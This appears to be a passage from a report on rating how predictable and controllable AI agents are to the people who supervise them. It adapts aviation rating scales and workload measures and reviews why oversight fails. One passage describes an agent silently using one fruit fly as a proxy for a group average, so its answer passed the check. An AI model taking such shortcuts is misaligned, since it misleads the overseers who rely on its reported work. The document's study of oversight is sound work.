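# Rating how controllable and predictable an AI agent feels to its human supervisor

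## What a supervisor of an AI agent does, and what could be rated

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which mostly replies to what a user types, an agent plans how to reach a goal and acts on the plan by editing files, running programs or changing records. The supervisor is the person who sets the agent's task, watches or reviews its work, and can stop or correct it. How hard this is depends on the agent, its interface, the task and the supervisor's knowledge. Supervisability is therefore how well an agent and its interface let a given supervisor anticipate, check, stop and correct the agent on a given task.

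Operators in other fields have long rated the machines they run. Test pilots use the Cooper-Harper scale to score how an aircraft handles in one defined task, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), and human-factors researchers ask operators to rate their workload, meaning the mental and physical effort needed to do a task to the required standard. With a comparable scale for AI agents, supervisors would rate how predictable an agent is, how much effort it takes to step in and how often the agent surprises them. The scale's usefulness would depend on whether supervisors also catch the errors of the agents they find easy to supervise.

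For example, a shop employee might ask an agent to raise the prices on all 200 product pages of the shop's website. The employee approves the agent's plan, which is simply to replace each old price with the one in the new price list, then watches the agent work and reviews the result. But 12 of the pages are for packs of six, and on those the agent enters the price of a single item.

Nothing in the plan would have revealed that mistake. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a user asks for and what an agent does. The user delegates decisions as well as work, because the agent settles details that the goal left open, such as what counts as the price of a pack. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*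 (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single action.

### Four forms of oversight work

Most research on human oversight is either conceptual or confined to artificial checking tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) instead reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 professional developers about how they oversaw the coding agents they used at work. It identifies four forms of oversight work.

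The earliest, a priori control, takes place before the agent has a task. The supervisor sets limits and standing instructions. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly revised a file that explained the code base to the agent. Others left the default settings alone. Several said they had little control over how the agent worked, whatever the settings. In the shop, a priori control might mean letting the agent edit only the price field.

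The next activity is co-planning. Developers drafted plans with the agent, questioned them, and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. When the agent's plan kept missing the point, one developer would write the crucial lines of code and give them to the agent as a starting point. Human-factors researchers call this compensation, meaning the extra effort an operator makes to get good results from a machine with shortcomings. Compensation is easy to overlook with agents because much of it happens before the run begins.

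Real-time monitoring means reading the agent's log or written reasoning as it works, and pausing or stopping it when necessary. The developers rarely did this; instead, they glanced at the log or noticed that a run was taking unusually long. Some also found that correcting an agent mid-run worked poorly, and one had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that live monitoring was rare because the developers delegated small tasks that finished quickly, so the finding may not apply to agents that run for hours.

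The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, or post hoc review. Some read every line of code that would enter a large existing system, but developers checked prototypes much less closely. Each correction meant more reading, because an agent may change other things while fixing a fault. To keep up, developers skimmed, assumed that the work matched the plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One developer who had shipped a feature in a programming language learned within the past month had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit".

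Seventeen interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Twelve of the developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and the division into four was partly shaped by the interview questions, which covered what people did before, during and after a run. It is still the most concrete description of the work available, and it makes a single rating harder to justify. An agent with a clear plan and an unreadable log could be easy to supervise during planning and hard to supervise afterwards, so a scale has to specify which part of the job the supervisor is rating.

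*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people must also judge an agent's conduct while it runs. Passi and Singh describe a case in which researchers asked an agent to compare the walking speed of fruit flies with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. The agent instead used one fly as a proxy for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within tolerance, and only a review of the steps revealed the shortcut. Such reviews can be long. In another case that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a single geography question.

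### Feeling in control and being in control

A supervisor's experience of an agent differs from the supervisor's actual control over it, and each has more than one part. The table defines five terms and applies them to the shop.

| Term | Meaning | In the price update |
|---|---|---|
| Felt predictability | How able a supervisor says they are to foresee what the agent will do | The employee's answer on a scale after the run |
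| Demonstrated predictability | How often the supervisor's forecasts of the agent's behaviour turn out right | The share of the employee's written forecasts that match the log |
| Intervention effort | The time and mental work a supervisor spends to notice a problem, step in and put it right | The minutes and concentration it takes to find and fix the pack prices |
| Surprise | An event in which the agent does something the supervisor did not expect, whether or not it does harm | The agent also rewrites a product description |
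| Oversight success | The supervisor catches the errors that matter and corrects them in time, without stopping much sound work | The employee fixes the 12 wrong pages before customers order from them, and seldom interrupts work on the other 188 |

Suppose the employee reads the plan, glances at the log and then opens ten of the 200 pages at random. This sample will miss all 12 faulty pages slightly more than half the time. When it does, the employee sees ten correct prices and can sincerely report that the agent was predictable, gave no surprises and needed no effort to correct. That report accurately describes the employee's experience, but oversight success is zero because the employee saw none of the errors.

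Surprise and intervention effort share this weakness. Few surprises may mean that the agent behaved as expected or that nobody was looking, and a supervisor who never notices a reason to intervene spends no effort on intervening. Conversely, an employee who opens all 200 pages may catch every fault but find the afternoon exhausting and give the agent a poor rating.

Forecasts are a firmer basis than feelings, but neither is a substitute for oversight success. An employee who predicts a correct price on every page will be right on 188 of them, or 94 per cent, without foreseeing any of the errors. Forecasts should therefore be judged by whether they identify the pages where the agent goes wrong.

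Researchers call it a dissociation when a subjective rating and measured performance move in different directions. An experimenter can look for one by planting errors, called seeded faults, in the agent's work and checking whether the supervisor catches them. There are reasons to expect dissociations with agents. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because a long run of success makes supervisors complacent. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that a person whose job is to approve what a computer has already decided may provide only a "veneer of human oversight". Both works offer arguments about how supervision fails, but neither measures how often it does.

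### Conditions for effective oversight

Several recent frameworks set out what a supervisor needs to have real control. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a seminar held in summer 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre, where researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law named four conditions. The supervisor must know the relevant facts (epistemic access), be able to change the outcome (causal power), have enough command of their own attention and conduct to act on what they know (self-control), and have fitting intentions. An employee who merely wants to finish the afternoon's work may lack fitting intentions.

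Passi and Singh's list also has four items: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. It omits the supervisor's motives and splits the Dagstuhl group's epistemic access into knowledge and observation. The employee might know that agents often confuse units but not see the price this agent has just entered on page 140. Intervention depends on the other three items, since a pause button is of no use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Yet Passi and Singh find that builders favour such buttons and prompts, partly because they are easier to make than a usable account of what the agent has done.

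A third framework came out of the Dagstuhl seminar's discussions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the supervisor gathers cues until there is enough evidence to justify stepping in. It separates two preconditions for stepping in. The first is the supervisor's oversight capability, which includes authority, skill, willingness and a correct grasp of the situation. The second is intervention feasibility, which depends on how often the available action is necessary, how much time and mental effort it takes, what it costs and what harm it might do. The shop's employee may have the authority and skill to correct any price, but if the site has no undo function, they would have to repair a fault on all 200 pages one page at a time.

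Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they warn that poor design can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They applied their framework to four fields, including air traffic control and insulin delivery, as a planning exercise. This revealed unclear roles but did not test whether supervisors who meet the conditions catch more errors. For a rating scale, the frameworks help to separate what supervisors can report from what they cannot. A supervisor knows how tiring a correction was and whether they had permission to make it, but asking them what they failed to observe is much less promising.

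### Law, standards and three views of what to measure

Oversight of high-risk AI systems is becoming a legal duty in the European Union. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and "unexpected performance", remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output), override or reverse the system's output, and stop the system in a safe state.

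These requirements do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. An agent that edits shop prices would ordinarily fall outside both groups.

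Article 14 gives providers no score or test for showing that oversight is effective. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses a legal scholar's warning that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", someone blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. That risk would grow if a provider could satisfy the law by showing that overseers felt in control.

ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. The system must be able to represent its state to the controller, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The specification also defines a "cost of control", the resources that control consumes together with its side effects, which is similar to intervention effort but broader. It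 treats controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. Meeting that prerequisite does not guarantee effective oversight, since the price agent could keep a perfect log and stop at once on command while the employee still missed the 12 pages.

Proposals for measuring oversight tend to include many measures. Langer and colleagues mention the supervisor's knowledge, motivation and cognitive load, the time to resolve a problem, and the AI system's performance with and without oversight. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, cognitive load and recovery. These lists do not settle which measure should count when two conflict, and there are three views on this. The first is that the supervisor's own judgement, given on a structured scale after a defined task, is the best guide, because only the supervisor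 knows how demanding the work was. The second is that impressions mislead, so researchers should measure the errors supervisors catch, the time they take and the sound work they interrupt. The third is that researchers should test the agent alone, for instance on how consistently it behaves and how reliably it stops on command.

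## The case for trusting a trained operator's rating

Flight testing is the main precedent for relying on an operator's judgement. An aircraft's handling qualities are the characteristics that determine how easily and precisely a pilot can perform tasks with it. In *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, Cooper and Harper (1969) considered three ways to assess these qualities: mathematical analysis, measurement of how accurately the pilot flies, and the pilot's own evaluation. They saw a use for all three, but argued that only the pilot could weigh the accuracy achieved against the effort it took.

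In *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation*, Harper and Cooper (1984) added that pilots and engineers often judge different things. Engineers usually see how the aircraft alone responds to its controls. Only the pilot experiences the aircraft and the pilot's own corrections working together. Those corrections change the motion, so an aircraft that settles smoothly after a single test input may still swing back and forth when a pilot tries to land it.

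Early simulator research showed the value of that experience. Engineers had expected that a faster response to the pitch control would always be better, but pilots who flew versions with a very fast, well-damped response called them "oscillatory, especially when tracking the target". Existing theory could not explain such comments, so engineers began to model the pilot as an active part of the system.

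### From Cooper's scale to the Cooper-Harper scale

George Cooper, of what is now NASA's Ames Research Center, published the first widely used rating scale in 1957. It ran from 1 to 10, with 10 labelled "unprintable", but a single score had to cover normal operation, emergency operation and whether the aircraft could still land. Robert Harper's laboratory at Cornell removed emergencies from its own scale, but used "fair" and "bad" for two scores each, which confused some pilots.

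Cooper and Harper published a joint scale in 1966 and issued the final version in 1969, after comments from users. Some users had complained that certain words had different connotations in the United States, England and France. *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications* (Bailey, Jackson and colleagues, 2009) still described the scale as the internationally accepted standard.

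### Three questions and ten scores

The pilot flies a defined task and then answers up to three yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the aircraft is controllable. If the pilot would lose control during any part of the task, the score is 10. The score applies to the task as set, so a fighter that oscillates more and more violently in simulated combat gets a 10 even if the motion stops once the pilot abandons the manoeuvre.

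If the aircraft is controllable, the pilot decides whether adequate performance is attainable with a tolerable workload. If it isn't, the pilot gives a score of 7, 8 or 9. If it is, the pilot then decides whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement, choosing from 1, 2 and 3 if so and from 4, 5 and 6 if not. The table gives the main distinctions between the scores.

| Score | Performance in the task | Compensation by the pilot |
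|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desired | Not a factor; the aircraft is excellent |
| 2 | Desired | Not a factor; the aircraft is good |
| 3 | Desired | Minimal |
| 4 | Desired | Moderate |
| 5 | Adequate | Considerable |
| 6 | Adequate | Extensive |
| 7 | Less than adequate | The most the pilot can tolerate, though control is not in question |
| 8 | Less than adequate | Considerable, merely to keep control |
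| 9 | Less than adequate | Intense, merely to keep control |
| 10 | Loss of control in some part of the task | Cannot prevent the loss of control |

The test team defines "desired" and "adequate" performance before the flight. Bailey and colleagues give standards for an offset landing. The pilot approaches 300 feet to one side of the runway's centreline, sidesteps towards it at a height of 200 feet, and lands. For desired performance, the aircraft must touch down between 1,000 and 1,500 feet past the start of the runway, within 10 feet of the centreline, while sinking at less than 4 feet per second. For adequate performance, it must touch down between 750 and 2,250 feet past the start, within 27 feet of the centreline, while sinking at less than 7 feet per second.

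Suppose a pilot lands 1,300 feet along the runway and 6 feet from the centreline, sinking at 3 feet per second, all within the desired standard. But during the sidestep the nose kept drifting, and the pilot had to make many small corrections to hold it in place. The aircraft was controllable and the workload was tolerable, so the answer to the first two questions is yes. The pilot wants the drift fixed, so the answer to the third is no, which leaves a rating of 4, 5 or 6. The rating is 4 because the pilot achieved desired performance with moderate compensation.

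Harper and Cooper advise pilots to go through the questions aloud and explain why they reject the neighbouring scores. They also cover a case the scale leaves out, in which the pilot reaches the desired standard only through extensive effort. They would expect a rating of 5, which the pilot can check by aiming only for the adequate standard and noting how much effort that takes.

### Why a good landing can earn a poor score

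The landing above gets a 4 because the pilot supplied some of the precision the aircraft lacked. Cooper and Harper count this compensation as part of the pilot's workload, on top of the work the task itself requires. Pilots adapt so well that they can achieve much the same accuracy in very different aircraft, but adapting leaves them less capacity to take on other duties and plan ahead. An exhausting aircraft could therefore score the same as an easy one on touchdown figures alone, and the difference might appear only when a radio call or a failure needed the pilot's attention.

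Counting the pilot's actions does not solve the problem, because control activity can fall as the handling gets worse. Bailey and colleagues point out that when a control system responds late, pilots typically make smaller inputs to avoid upsetting the aircraft. The pilot's rating still reflects the extra mental effort.

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that ratings combine performance with effort. McDonnell (1968), in *Pilot Rating Techniques for the Estimation and Evaluation of Handling Qualities*, collected ratings in a simulated tracking task while measuring accuracy and control behaviour. The results indicated that pilots probably based their ratings on their performance and on how hard it was to maintain. The evidence is modest because the experiment used Cooper's earlier scale and only a couple of pilots.

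Asking operators how much they had to compensate for the system is the most useful idea that AI supervision could borrow from flight testing. Imagine that two agents each enter 200 correct prices on a shop's website. The first needs one line of instruction. For the second, the employee has to write a rule for multipacks, divide the job into ten batches and check each batch before starting the next. An evaluator who counted errors in the finished pages would score the two agents the same, but asking the employee how much they had to compensate would reveal the difference.

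### What gives a score its meaning

A score applies to a particular combination of pilot, aircraft and task. Harper and Cooper give the example of a 150-millisecond delay in an aircraft's pitch response. A pilot may barely notice it during aggressive manoeuvring, but it causes a substantial oscillation when the pilot tries to hold the nose on a chosen point. Calling such an aircraft "a 3" would be meaningless without naming the task. The description must also cover the conditions, such as turbulence, darkness and the pilot's other duties. Cooper and Harper usually traced large disagreements between pilots to incomplete test planning.

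The task also has to be repeatable. Pilots fly each version of the aircraft until they think another run would not change their opinion. They do not know its technical settings, and the test team brings some versions back later under a different number to check whether a pilot gives the same aircraft the same score. Harper and Cooper suggest adding a third to a half more evaluations for these hidden repeats, while Bailey and colleagues say repeats usually make up 10 to 20 per cent of the test programme.

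Bailey and colleagues require performance standards that the pilot can observe, and they recommend reporting the measured result to the pilot after the task. A pilot who rates a landing therefore knows where the aircraft touched down. The shop's employee may not know that 12 pages are wrong, and would then be rating effort against an imagined result. The aviation precedent supports ratings by operators who know how well the task went. For it to support a scale for AI agents as well, whoever uses the scale would need to tell supervisors about the errors they had missed before asking for a score.

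Besides flying skill, training teaches test pilots to treat difficulty in flying an aircraft as information about the aircraft. Most other pilots learn to master whatever aircraft they are given, so they tend to blame themselves when it is hard to fly. The scale's simple appearance can also mislead people. Green, Andrews and Gallagher (1993), in *Interpreted Cooper-Harper for Broader Use*, warn that operational pilots who join simulator studies may not understand the scale and may play down their confusion to be helpful. Office workers supervising an agent could likewise blame their own instructions for its faults and choose a plausible number on an unfamiliar form.

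Evaluators should still resemble the people who will use the machine. Cooper and Harper generally want each pilot to judge an aircraft by their own skill. To study the effect of skill, they want researchers to recruit pilots with different levels of experience. An expert who guesses how a novice would cope adds another source of error.

Written or recorded comments complete the evaluation. Cooper and Harper call the number a shorthand and want pilots to describe what they saw and felt during the flight or immediately afterwards. Comments can also reveal whose standard a pilot had in mind. In one test of an airliner's landing approach, an airline pilot gave some versions a 5 or a 6, meaning they were tolerable for the job. Those ratings were the pilot's own judgement, but the pilot later remarked that the airline's management would refuse to buy any aircraft rated worse than 4.5.

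### How far pilots disagree

Harper and Cooper say that a rating should differ by less than one point from the central tendency of the ratings for the same aircraft. This is a target for a well-run experiment, and pilots do not always meet it. Bailey and colleagues describe aircraft versions that some test pilots rated 4 and others rated 7. All the pilots could achieve the desired performance, but the aircraft rolled so abruptly that the pilots had to move the controls smoothly and deliberately. Some considered this moderate compensation, while others found the roll so objectionable that they thought it had to be fixed.

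Bailey and colleagues defend both scores as accurate reflections of the aircraft, because the pilots' comments explained them. Those explanations are enough for an engineer who wants to know what to repair. But a buyer who saw only one pilot's score could make the wrong choice, since a gap of three points separates an aircraft with a minor annoyance from one with a major deficiency. The pilots who chose 7 also departed from the scale's wording, which reserves that score for aircraft that cannot deliver adequate performance with a tolerable workload.

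Differences in technique can have a similar effect. Green and colleagues describe an aircraft that sways from side to side. A pilot who knows how best to counter the motion has little trouble, but one without that knowledge struggles and gives a poor rating. Harper and Cooper add that motives can also distort ratings, as when a pilot favours a particular design, wants to appear skilful, or is competing for a place on a mission and reluctant to admit to difficulties.

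Recruiting more pilots is an expensive remedy. In an experiment that Harper and Cooper cite, a few pilots making long evaluations produced the same central tendency as a larger group making short ones, and gave better comments. They therefore recommend starting with very few pilots, sometimes only one. The US military's handbook for fixed-wing aircraft recommends three to six for each test condition. Samples of that size can expose a serious fault, but they cannot reliably distinguish two aircraft of similar quality. Bailey and colleagues concede that most programmes could not afford enough highly qualified pilots to reach statistical significance.

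Even so, a single trained pilot can make fine distinctions. Green and colleagues report a test in which an engineering test pilot gave more than 60 ratings during steady turns in a small helicopter. The ratings were orderly enough to map regions of flight whose ratings differed by half a point. The test doesn't show whether a second pilot's ratings would have put the boundaries in the same places.

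### Averages and single numbers

The scale is ordinal, so its scores rank aircraft without showing how far apart they are. Nobody has demonstrated that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. Cooper and Harper accepted this and warned engineers against arithmetic that assumes equal steps. McDonnell listed averaging among the misuses of rating scales and tried to correct the underlying problem by surveying 65 professionals to estimate how far apart the scales' descriptive phrases were. According to Bailey and colleagues, Cooper later replied that equal intervals were not clearly essential and that engineers should examine the comments behind differing scores.

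The US Army's standard for helicopters and the military handbook for fixed-wing aircraft both set the limit for the best category at 3.5, but the Army standard applies it to the mean of the pilots' scores and the handbook applies it to the median, the middle score. If three pilots give scores of 3, 3 and 6, the aircraft passes on the median, which is 3, but fails on the mean, which is 4. Using the median avoids assuming that the steps between scores are equal, but it also hides the one pilot's serious trouble. The handbook partly guards against this by also requiring the pilots' comments to show that they were satisfied.

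*The Cranfield aircraft handling qualities rating scale* (2016) makes a different criticism, that the Cooper-Harper scale is poor at diagnosing what is wrong because it has only one dimension. It adds that critics have found the scale's reliability poor. The Cranfield scale uses several scores instead of one and draws on both the Cooper-Harper scale and NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that divides workload into parts such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. In early simulator trials with refuelling and landing tasks, its results correlated strongly with Cooper-Harper ratings and gave more information about the source of a problem. The correlation suggests that the two scales measure much the same overall quality, but it does not show that pilots agree with one another any better on the newer scale.

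Payne and Harris, in *A psychometric approach to the development of a multidimensional scale*, give further reason to separate the components. They asked 141 test pilots to assess their aircraft in seven common manoeuvres, and found five stable dimensions of handling in a statistical analysis of the answers. Together, the five were highly significant predictors of Cooper-Harper ratings, but which of them contributed to the prediction varied, so two aircraft with the same rating may have different faults.

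Cooper and Harper answer that pilots' comments were always meant to provide the diagnosis. But they acknowledge that engineers neglect comments more than any other evaluation data, because the text is bulky and hard to analyse. Separate scores for each component are easier to compare across pilots, but comments can describe a fault that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire. Anyone designing a scale for agents would have good reason to collect both, since an agent may be easy to stop but hard to predict.

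### Faults that ordinary tasks do not reveal

Some aircraft have flown well for several flights and then become dangerous when the pilot had to fly more precisely. In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's response and enlarge the motion they are meant to cancel. This instability arises from the combination of pilot and aircraft, and can occur even when neither would oscillate alone.

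The Space Shuttle's landing tests in 1977 are a well-known case. The first four landings, on a dry lakebed, were uneventful, and Bailey and colleagues describe the handling in these tests as generally quite good. On the fifth, the pilot was aiming for a particular touchdown point on a concrete runway, saw that the Shuttle was about to overshoot it, and tried to correct. The nose began to pitch up and down seven seconds before touchdown, and the Shuttle began rolling from side to side two seconds later. It bounced, rolled more strongly, and skipped and hopped along the runway.

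Part of the cause was a delay present in every landing. Because of the Shuttle's geometry, the pilot could not perceive a change in flight path until almost a second after moving the controls. Redesigning the control system at that stage would have been extremely expensive, so engineers made the controls less sensitive when an oscillation seemed likely, and pilots trained extensively to avoid provoking one. The underlying weakness remained, and another Shuttle was beginning to oscillate as it touched down in March 1982.

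Defenders of pilot ratings reply that the test task must be hard enough to expose such faults. Bailey and colleagues recommend demanding both precision and speed, because a pilot with plenty of time can slow down and avoid the problem. The offset landing does this because the sidestep forces the pilot to make active corrections close to the ground, though a gentle sidestep can still leave a fault hidden. Bailey and colleagues also don't count a landing as desired performance if it involves any pilot-induced oscillation, however accurate the touchdown. They urge test teams to search deliberately for weaknesses, which managers often resist because it looks like an attempt to make the project fail.

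The reply is sound, but it means a good score is only as informative as the tasks used to produce it. Harper and Cooper note that analysis and ground simulation had failed to predict serious oscillations in four fighter aircraft and the Shuttle. A common cause was delay in complex electronic control systems, and test teams had not recognised the shortcomings of some simulators. Even a skilled pilot cannot report a fault that never occurs during testing. Similarly, a supervisor who has only watched an agent update single items has no basis for rating how it handles multipacks.

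The same principle applies when a machine does most of the flying. Bailey and colleagues want pilots to fly the automated tasks by hand, so that they understand what the automation has to achieve. Pilots should then rate how well they can take over partway through a task, and how well they can finish it after the automation fails. Tests of such failures often allow at least one second before the pilot reacts, and longer if the pilot's attention is divided. Cooper and Harper recommend introducing failures at random while the pilot is absorbed in the task. In an equivalent test for the shop, the agent would go wrong without warning while the employee was busy with other work, and the employee would give a rating only after trying to correct the prices.

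## Ratings adapted for people who supervise machines

Cooper and Harper designed their scale for pilots flying by hand. People who supervise machines spend most of their effort reading, remembering and deciding, and observers can see little of that effort. From the 1980s onwards, researchers adapted the rating approach to this kind of work. Some measured the person's workload instead of rating the machine, while others kept Cooper and Harper's decision tree and rewrote its questions.

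### The NASA Task Load Index

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is the standard workload questionnaire. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed it over three years, with more than 40 experiments in laboratories, simulators and aircraft. According to NASA's manual, an earlier version had nine subscales, but some, such as fatigue, proved irrelevant to workload, and others, such as stress and frustration, overlapped. The final version has six subscales. Mental, physical and temporal demand describe what the task imposes on the person, while effort, performance and frustration describe how the person fares with it.

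After the task, the person marks a point on a line for each subscale, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. A higher rating means more workload on every subscale. The performance line therefore runs from good to poor, so people who think they did well give themselves a low rating. According to the manual, this order has confused some people.

People also differ in what they mean by workload. Some think mainly of time pressure, and others assume that the workload must have been low if they performed well. To allow for this, each person compares the six subscales in all 15 possible pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times the person picks a subscale is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15. Multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 15 gives the overall score, which is a weighted mean.

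Suppose the shop's employee has read the agent's plan, glanced at the log and opened ten of the 200 pages without finding a fault. The table gives invented ratings and weights for that afternoon.

| Subscale | What the employee rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, remembering and searching the task took | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 5 | 0 | 0 |
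| Temporal demand | How much time pressure there was | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Effort | How hard the employee had to work to do this well | 35 | 4 | 140 |
| Performance | How successful the employee was (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged the employee felt | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Total | | | 15 | 465 |

The workload score is 465 divided by 15, or 31. Suppose a colleague supervises the same job by opening all 200 pages, and finds and corrects all 12 wrong prices. Using the same weights, the colleague rates mental demand 70, physical demand 10, temporal demand 60, effort 75, performance 5 and frustration 60, which gives a score of 60. A manager who compared only the scores would prefer the first afternoon, even though nobody noticed the errors then.

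The first employee's performance rating is also based on a false belief. After learning about the 12 pages, the employee might change that rating from 10 to 80, which would raise the overall score from 31 to about 40 even though the work was the same.

Sandra Hart, who helped develop the index, reviewed 550 studies in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006). She noted that performance doesn't always reflect workload, since a person may do a difficult task well but under unacceptable strain. Watching for rare events can also be very tiring because it is boring, even when it looks undemanding. Supervising a reliable agent may be this kind of work.

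Hart's review also shows that a single score means little by itself. Researchers have not agreed on a "redline" above which workload is too high, and a person's rating of one task can depend on what they did just before it. Many researchers skip the 15 comparisons and take a plain average, which for the first employee would be 22.5 instead of 31. In 29 studies that compared the two methods, the plain average was sometimes more sensitive to changes in the task, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive. The index is therefore most useful for comparing versions of one task, such as the same employee supervising the same price update through two interfaces.

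The manual reports that in simulations of helicopter flight and supervisory control, people gave much the same ratings while watching a replay as they had during the task. Someone studying agents could likewise have a supervisor replay an agent's log and rate each stage separately.

But the index has no question about whether the machine was predictable or easy to stop. A high score might come from the agent, the interface, a badly laid-out price list, or the supervisor's own diligence.

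### The decision tree for mental workload

In 1983 Walter Wierwille and John Casali published a modified Cooper-Harper scale for tasks whose workload comes from perceiving, thinking or communicating. It keeps the original decision tree and ten scores, but operators use it to rate a task's mental workload instead of an aircraft's handling.

Wierwille, Skipper and Rieger, in *Decision Tree Rating Scales for Workload Estimation*, compared the modified scale with five variants. Thirty-six pilots flew a simulator in two experiments, with six pilots using each version. In one experiment they listened for their own call sign and several permutations of it, which came every 12, 5 or 2 seconds. In the other they solved wind-navigation problems at three levels of difficulty. Only the modified scale and a computerised copy of it distinguished the levels of load reliably in both experiments. The variants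 that did not included a 15-point version and a table without the decision tree.

The ratings also nearly matched those from earlier experiments with the same tasks, so the scale appears to be repeatable. But it must have been obvious to the pilots that the call signs were coming faster, while an agent's mistakes can be much easier to miss.

### A scale for operators who work through a display

Operators of unmanned vehicles are closer than pilots to the shop's employee. A pilot sits in the aircraft and controls it directly, while these operators manage a mission from elsewhere, often with a display as their only link to the vehicle. In *Modified Cooper Harper Scales for Assessing Unmanned Vehicle Displays*, Donmez, Brzezinski and colleagues (2008) give this as their reason for changing the original scale. On the modified scale, operators would rate how well the display helped them take in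 information, analyse it, decide and act.

An earlier version from 2006 covered the first three of those stages but left out acting. It also used technical terms that operators misunderstood, and ranked faults strictly by stage, although a fault at any stage can wreck a mission. The final scale appears in a conference paper with the same title, by Donmez, Cummings and colleagues (2010). The operator answers up to three questions: whether the mission task can be completed safely, whether the display helps complete it, and whether the display supports re-planning. A "no" leads to a set of faults, and the operator picks the one that fits best.

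| Where the answers lead | Score | Fault in the display |
|---|---|---|
| The operator cannot complete the task safely | 10 | Critical information is missing, impossible to find or too slow to arrive |
| | 9 | The way to act on a decision is confusing, or invites mistakes |
| The task is safe, but the display does not help | 8 | Clutter or poor alerts fail to direct the operator's attention |
| | 7 | An operator returning from another task cannot see what has changed |
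| | 6 | The operator has to find related information and combine it unaided |
| | 5 | Acting on a decision takes needless steps or too long |
| The display helps, but not with re-planning | 4 | It shows no alternatives, consequences or uncertainty |
| | 3 | It supports decisions, but the operator cannot adjust the constraints |
| The display is acceptable | 2 | Only minor matters of taste, such as fonts |
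| | 1 | None, and the operator does not have to compensate |

Most of these faults can also occur in an agent's interface. If the pack prices were hard to find among thousands of routine log entries, the employee might give the log an 8. A log that didn't show which pages the agent had changed while the employee was serving a customer might get a 7.

Because each score corresponds to a specific fault, the designer learns what to repair, whereas a 5 on the original Cooper-Harper scale means little without the pilot's comments. But a display with two faults gets only one number, and the ranking may not suit every job. For example, the scale ranks needless steps (5) as worse than hidden uncertainty (4), but an employee would probably rather make an extra click than not know that the agent was unsure about the pack prices.

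To illustrate a score of 8, Donmez and colleagues describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground near Nantucket in 1995, about 35 hours after leaving Bermuda. Soon after departure, the ship's GPS had lost its satellite signal and begun estimating the position by dead reckoning. The display showed this with a very small indicator among other information, and an alarm sounded only briefly, in the chart room instead of at the watch officer's console. The crew never noticed, so if someone had asked them to rate the display the next morning, they would have had no reason to mention the fault.

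Sixty students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took part in the scale's trial. Each spent 15 minutes supervising either one simulated aircraft searching a canal for ships or four simulated robots searching a warehouse for victims. Half then used the general scale, and half used a version reworded for their mission.

Of the 57 students who found faults in their display, 49 (86 per cent) said the scale had helped them do so, and 18 (32 per cent) said they could not have recognised the faults without it. These figures report the students' opinions. No group searched for faults without the scale, and the researchers did not compare it with other methods such as expert review.

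The ratings did correlate with how often the experimenter saw students use the display incorrectly. None of the 16 students who made some or many such mistakes called the display acceptable, compared with 9 of the 44 who made few or none. The odds of a better rating were about six times higher in the second group, though with so few students the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20.

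Mission success, which the experimenter also judged, had no significant relationship with the ratings, but the sample was small, so this is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The trial does support the scale as a measure of how awkward a display is to use. The students used a slightly earlier wording of the scale. Nobody chose its seventh score, "change blindness", so the researchers replaced it with the fault about switching between tasks.

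The one clear advantage of the reworded version was that it helped students identify a serious fault. Nine of the 15 students who used it for the robots reported trouble sending a robot to an exact spot, and none of the 15 who used the general version mentioned this. Many students disliked the language of both versions, and 43 per cent found it too technical.

### Recent ratings that involve AI

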